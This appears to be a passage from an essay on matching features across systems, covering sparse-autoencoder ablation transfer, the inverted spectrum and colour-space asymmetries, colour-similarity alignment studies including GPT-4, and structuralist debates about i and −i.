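Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested independently trained dictionaries. For each of three settings, Li trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a vision model from different random starts and matched their elements by direction. Li then ablated an element and, separately, its match. If δ and δ′ are the resulting changes in the model's output, the error is

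$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

where the sums run over all test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects was at most half as large as the original effect.

| Model and layer | Dictionary elements | Pairs that passed, out of 2,560 | Wrong predictions from the edited layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 34 |
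| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 23 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 34 |

None of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs passed, so the successes were not due to chance. But similar directions did not guarantee a pass. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed. This can happen when two elements add the same direction to different parts of an image.

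The last column of the table shows how much the ablations added to what the activations already revealed. Li predicted the outcome from the vectors that the two elements add at the edited layer, without running the later layers. The difference between these vectors, measured in the same way as ε, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the elements' activations, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Predicting a pass whenever this value was at most 0.25 was correct for about 99% of pairs.

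The agreement arises because both ablations use the same later layers. If two elements add exactly the same vectors on every input, removing either must have the same effect. The ablation can add information only about how much the later layers amplify or suppress the remaining differences. On images that Li had not used to select it, one pair had a difference of 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, so it failed despite looking like a good match.

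Matching features by their causal effect also requires steering with the right sign. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the dictionary element closest to one feature pointed in the opposite direction. Steering it in the usual direction had a measured effect of exactly zero because the output stage turns negative values into zero, but the effect appeared when the sign was reversed.

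Two different models don't share their later layers, so similar activations don't guarantee similar effects. Ablations can therefore reveal differences that can't be seen from activations alone, for example that both models detect a vole but only one uses the feature to choose a caption. But to compare the effects, the researcher needs either outputs with a known correspondence or internal effects irregular enough to be matched without one.

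## Colour inversion and whether tied matchings differ

When the similarities leave several matchings tied, known pairs, sparsity and causal role can help a researcher find the true one, provided there is one. If two matchings both fit perfectly, there may be no further fact that makes only one of them correct. Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem involving colours since the seventeenth century.

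### The inverted spectrum

In 1689, John Locke imagined that a violet gives one person the experience that a marigold gives another, and vice versa. Both people call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and both sort flowers equally well, so Locke thought that nobody could discover the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* surveys many later versions, which usually exchange red and green as well. (Qualia are what experiences are like for the person having them.) Ross points out in *Spectrum inversion* that the usual name is misleading, because the swap exchanges opposite poles of colour space rather than reversing the order of colours in the rainbow.

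To turn this into a matching problem, let the items be coloured surfaces, and let D<sub>ij</sub> be how different surfaces i and j look to a person called Nonvert. A second person, Invert, sees surface i the way Nonvert sees surface σ(i). Invert's distances are then

$$D'_{ij}=D_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}$$

If σ is an automorphism of D, the two matrices are identical, and Invert and Nonvert agree about how similar any two surfaces look. Two matchings then fit perfectly. One pairs each surface with itself, so Invert's tomatoes go with Nonvert's tomatoes. The other pairs surfaces that cause the same experience, so Invert's tomatoes go with Nonvert's grass.

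### Is colour space symmetric?

The inversion stays hidden only if σ is an automorphism. Colours differ in hue, saturation (how vivid they are) and lightness. One natural way to model Locke's swap is to rotate the hue circle by 180 degrees, which exchanges red with green and blue with yellow. But the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. Invert would therefore judge the most vivid "blue" surfaces to be lighter than the most vivid "yellow" ones, and the inversion would show up in the ratings.

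In 1999, the psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three other inversions that avoid this problem. We can write a colour as (r, y, w), where r runs from green to red, y from blue to yellow and w from black to white, with zero in the middle of each scale.

| Inversion | (r, y, w) becomes | How a vivid light yellow looks | How a vivid red looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | (−r, y, w) | Light yellow | Green |
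| Blue–yellow and black–white | (r, −y, −w) | Dark blue | Red |
| All three axes | (−r, −y, −w) | Dark blue | Green |

If all three were exact, they and the identity would form a group of four, so four matchings would tie. A light orange would share its orbit with a light yellowish green, a dark purple and a dark bluish green. Anchoring that orange would leave only one matching, while anchoring a medium grey would leave all four.

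Human colour space has further asymmetries, though. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between yellow and green. The Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colours, reflects this by spacing red, yellow, green, blue and purple evenly around a circle. Blue and red are two steps apart, with purple between them, while the other neighbouring pairs among the four basic hues are one step apart. Each of Palmer's inversions would map blue and red onto a pair only one step apart.

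One reflection of the Munsell circle, which keeps purple in place and exchanges red with blue and yellow with green, does preserve these gaps. Lightness rules it out too, because the purest examples of the six primary colours, including black and white, differ in lightness. MacLaury (1999) notes this in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument* and argues that people would therefore reveal an inversion when choosing the best example of each colour.

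Other asymmetries concern categories and feelings. Dark yellow looks brown, which seems a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Red seems warm and blue cool, and the philosopher C. L. Hardin has discussed whether this is more than a learned association with temperature. Unwin says red, unlike green, seems to advance towards the viewer, and suggests such differences may have a physiological explanation.

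The symmetry of colour space depends on which relations between colours one counts. Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, model hue as a circle that any rotation maps onto itself. They treat exact symmetry as an idealisation and expect real perception to depart from it. They propose comparing two people by first testing whether their hue circles have the same topology. That test could show that both people have a circle of hues, but not which hues match, because rotating a circle does not change its topology. Their finer comparison of distances could help match the hues only if the spacing around the circle is uneven.

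### What asymmetry leaves open

The asymmetry of human colour space is a good objection to the claim that ordinary people's colour experiences might be inverted without anyone noticing. Defenders answer that the thought experiment needs only a possible creature, not a human one. Sydney Shoemaker suggested a person who sees only black, white and greys. If the greys are evenly spaced, reversing the scale preserves every distance. Ned Block argued that creatures could have experiences like ours without the particular asymmetries of human vision. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that every possible space of such qualities must be asymmetric, in which case neither kind of creature could exist.

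Even if they are right, asymmetry shows only that the same set of experiences can't be rearranged without changing the similarities between them. Another creature could still have experiences unlike any of ours, arranged exactly as our colours are. Similarly, the distances between five cities could be proportional to those in the animal table, with only one way to match the cities to the animals, even though cities and animals are different kinds of thing.

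Behaviour can reveal how a person's experiences relate to each other, but not a difference that leaves all those relations intact. Palmer called this general limit the isomorphism constraint. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, disagree about what follows from it. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) accepts the constraint as plausible but argues that it poses no difficulty for functionalism, partly because colour experience also depends on relations outside colour space. Viger (1999), in *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences*, argues that science can investigate the processes by which the brain produces experience, so there is no reason to posit differences that science cannot investigate.

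### Matching 93 colours without labels

An experiment can test the symmetry directly. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had red–green deficiencies. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, too few to reconstruct an individual's colour space, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time. This gave each pair about five ratings at most.

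They then matched the colours of two groups with a Gromov-Wasserstein solver, which used only the distances within each group. They ran it 200 times for each pair of groups and kept the coupling with the lowest objective value. The table gives averages over 20 random pairs of groups. The correlations come from one example of each kind.

| Groups compared | Correlation of distances | Right colour ranked first | Among the first three | Among the first five |
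|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Within each kind of vision, about half the colours were matched to their exact partner and nearly all (94% on average) to that partner or a close neighbour, as expected if noise mainly confuses neighbouring shades. This also counts against a large hidden symmetry. If a red–green inversion fitted equally well, about half the comparisons should have come out inverted, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% average.

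Matching across the two kinds of vision failed, despite a correlation of 0.66. If the similarities were independent, a correlation above about 0.44 would be enough to match 93 items (see *Near-symmetries and noise*). Kawakita and colleagues think local differences are the likely cause, because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others. In their simulations, matching accuracy ranged from almost perfect to chance for pairs of structures with a correlation of about 0.7.

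An inversion would preserve the similarities, but here the similarities themselves differ, so the failed match is not evidence of an inversion. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) reports that Naotsugu Tsuchiya, a co-author of the study, said that what is red for one group may be green for another. The matching rates don't support such a specific claim, since they show only that the solver found no reliable correspondence.

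The successful matches also could not reveal a perfectly hidden inversion. If some participants were inverted along an exact symmetry, their ratings would be the same as everyone else's, and the pooled distances would not change. The experiment tests whether colour space has such a symmetry, not whether anyone is inverted. Averaging across participants could also hide individual differences. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings per person.

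### A language model with human colour similarities

An earlier experiment shows that a system can match people's colour similarities without any visual input. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the same 93 colours, given as hexadecimal codes such as #FF0000 for pure red. For comparison, they calculated distances between the colours in RGB, which describes colours as amounts of red, green and blue, and in LAB, which is meant to reflect perceived differences.

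| Compared with people with typical vision | Rank correlation | Right colour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB correlated better with human ratings than GPT-3.5 did but matched fewer colours, so the correlation was again a poor guide to whether the items would match. GPT-4's 91.4% is higher than the 51% between groups of people, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like each other, because the comparison with GPT-4 pooled all 426 people with typical vision, which reduces the noise.

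In their 2025 paper, Kawakita and colleagues describe a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They use the GPT-4 result as a warning, and don't conclude that GPT-4 sees colours as people do. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, makes the same point against stronger interpretations in the press. Language models can produce human-like colour similarities, but this doesn't show that they have colour experiences, so a match between two people can't by itself show that their experiences are the same.

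The ratings also may not measure experience at all. Moriguchi and colleagues compared children's and adults' judgements of colour similarity, and Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) presents their study as a new way to investigate conscious experience in young children. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) reply that models of basic colour signals can account for the pattern of similarities well. The visual system represents colour at many stages, from the cones in the eye to the cortex, and a change at any of them could alter the ratings. Bosten and Franklin also reproduced the apparent differences between age groups by adding noise to the adults' answers.

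The poor match with LAB doesn't answer this criticism, because LAB is only one simple model and describes little of what happens at each stage of vision. Kawakita and colleagues themselves warn that similarity ratings may include information that isn't part of the experience, such as knowledge of concepts. Brain recordings have a similar limit. In an experiment reported in Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, Andreas Bartels and Michael Bannert used shared patterns of brain activity in 15 people to predict which colour a person was looking at, but Bartels said that this could not show how it feels to see red.

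### Two square roots of minus one

Mathematics has an exact tie with no noise and no hidden experiences. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i. Complex conjugation sends a + bi to a − bi, so it exchanges them, and it preserves both addition and multiplication. For example,

$$(2+3i)(1+i)=-1+5i\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2-3i)(1-i)=-1-5i$$

Everything true of i that can be stated using only addition and multiplication is therefore also true of −i. Yet i and −i are different numbers. If they were equal, 2i would be 0, so i would be 0 and its square could not be −1.

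This is a problem for *ante rem* structuralism, the view that numbers are places in a structure that exists independently of any example of it. On this view, there is nothing more to a number than its relations to the other numbers. Jukka Keränen argued in 2001 that the view therefore can't explain why i and −i are different, since they have the same relations. *What i and -i could not be* puts the problem more simply: if a number is just a structural property, i and −i appear to be the same number.

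James Ladyman replied in 2005 that a relation can show that two things are distinct even if it holds equally in both directions. The sum of i and −i is 0, but the sum of i and itself is not. So each number has a relation to the other that it doesn't have to itself. The mouse and the vole differ in this way too, because the mouse is at distance 1 from the vole and 0 from itself.

*Realistic structuralism's identity crisis* objects that this fails when two places have exactly the same relations to everything, including themselves. Examples are two unconnected nodes in a graph and two duplicate features at distance 0. The paper concludes that structuralists should not treat the places in such structures as objects in their own right. Ladyman's reply also proves only that there are two items, without identifying which item in another copy of the structure corresponds to each.

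Shapiro, in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, rejects the demand for a distinguishing property. He argues that mathematicians rely on a notion of identity that they can't define in other terms, and that the symbol "i" works like a parameter in a proof. A mathematician who writes "let c be one of the two roots" must use c consistently but need not say which root it is. If two textbooks made opposite choices, none of their theorems would conflict. Normand (2018), in *Criteria of identity and the hermeneutic goal of ante rem structuralism*, objects that this appeal to mathematical practice begs the question, because Keränen's challenge is whether structuralism is the right interpretation of that practice.

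### Two views of a tied matching

On the structural view, a feature is nothing more than its place in a pattern. Two exactly tied matchings preserve the pattern equally well, so they describe the same correspondence in different notation, and either can be used. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes a similar approach in consciousness research, which defines the redness of red by its relations to other colours, such as being more similar to orange than to blue. The structural view is attractive because it posits only facts that could make a difference to some relation.

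On the external view, one matching is right because features also have causes and referents outside the pattern. The same problem arises for computers. Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, compare i and −i with logical duals, such as AND and OR. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. It computes AND if high means "true" and OR if high means "false". The pattern of voltages is the same either way, but the difference can matter once the output is connected to an alarm.

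To match colours, one still has to decide which fact outside the geometry counts. Matching by cause pairs Invert's experience of tomatoes with Nonvert's experience of tomatoes, while matching by inner quality pairs it with Nonvert's experience of grass. *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999) argues that even if colour space has symmetries, an undetectable inversion is possible only if experience depends solely on what is inside the person. If experience depends partly on the objects people see, the match by cause may be the only correct one. Locke accepted inner differences but thought that neither person's ideas would be false, since each would reliably distinguish violets from marigolds.

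### A feature for left and a feature for right

Neural networks are an easier test because a researcher can inspect their causes and effects. Suppose a vision network has a feature L that is active when an object is on the left of a photograph and a feature R that is active when one is on the right. For every photograph x, the training set also contains its mirror image mx, and R(x) = L(mx). Every other feature F responds equally to both versions. Then

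$$\sum_x L(x)F(x)=\sum_x L(mx)F(mx)=\sum_x R(x)F(x)$$

The first step only reorders the photographs. L and R therefore have the same similarity to every other feature, and swapping them is an automorphism. If a second network has a corresponding pair, X and Y, both ways of matching L and R to X and Y fit perfectly.

Now suppose someone shows both networks a photograph with a dog on the left, and L and Y become active. L should be matched with Y. If a researcher matched L with X instead and used X to steer a robot away from obstacles on the left, the robot would avoid the wrong side. Matching L with X was wrong even before the photograph was shown, because Y would have responded to objects on the left, so the external view gives the right answer here.

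A defender of the structural view can accept this by including the inputs and outputs in the structure. The swap is then no longer an automorphism, because it changes which photographs activate which feature. This reply is reasonable, but the defender must give up the claim that either matching will do whenever the similarities tie. If only the similarities tie, either matching will do only for uses that depend on nothing else.

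The structural view is more convincing when the symmetry extends to everything the features do. Suppose L and R are instead two hidden units with identical weights, so that researchers could not tell them apart by showing the network photographs or by ablating either unit (see *Breaking ties with causal role*), and the second network has an identical pair. Each network still has two units, just as −1 has two square roots, but neither unit has a particular counterpart in the other network. Someone could insist that there is a further fact about which units correspond, as believers in undetectable inversion do about experience, but it would make no difference to anything a researcher might want to do with the match.

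### Why near-symmetries are different

None of this applies to a near-symmetry, which changes some similarities slightly. In ordinary text, for example, "right" also means "correct", and most people write with their right hand. If two language models both reflect such differences, their features for left and right differ in their similarities to other features. Even on the structural view, then, one matching fits better than the other.

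Noise can hide this difference without removing it. A researcher may then have no better option than to guess, and may guess wrong.

The structural view can also lead to the wrong matching, because pairing "left" with "right" fits better when the small difference goes in opposite directions in the two models (see *Near-symmetries and noise*). A structuralist who considers only similarities would have to call this match correct, although the two features respond to opposite words.

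One could try to extend the structural view by ignoring all differences below some tolerance. But small differences add up. Combining two automorphisms always gives another automorphism, whereas for near-symmetries the cost c, the summed squared change in the similarities, satisfies only

$$\sqrt{c(\sigma\circ\tau)}\le\sqrt{c(\sigma)}+\sqrt{c(\tau)}$$

Ten relabellings with a cost of 1 each can therefore combine into one with a cost of up to 100. On a colour chart, swapping two neighbouring shades may be too small a change to notice, but enough of these swaps in a row can move red to where green was.
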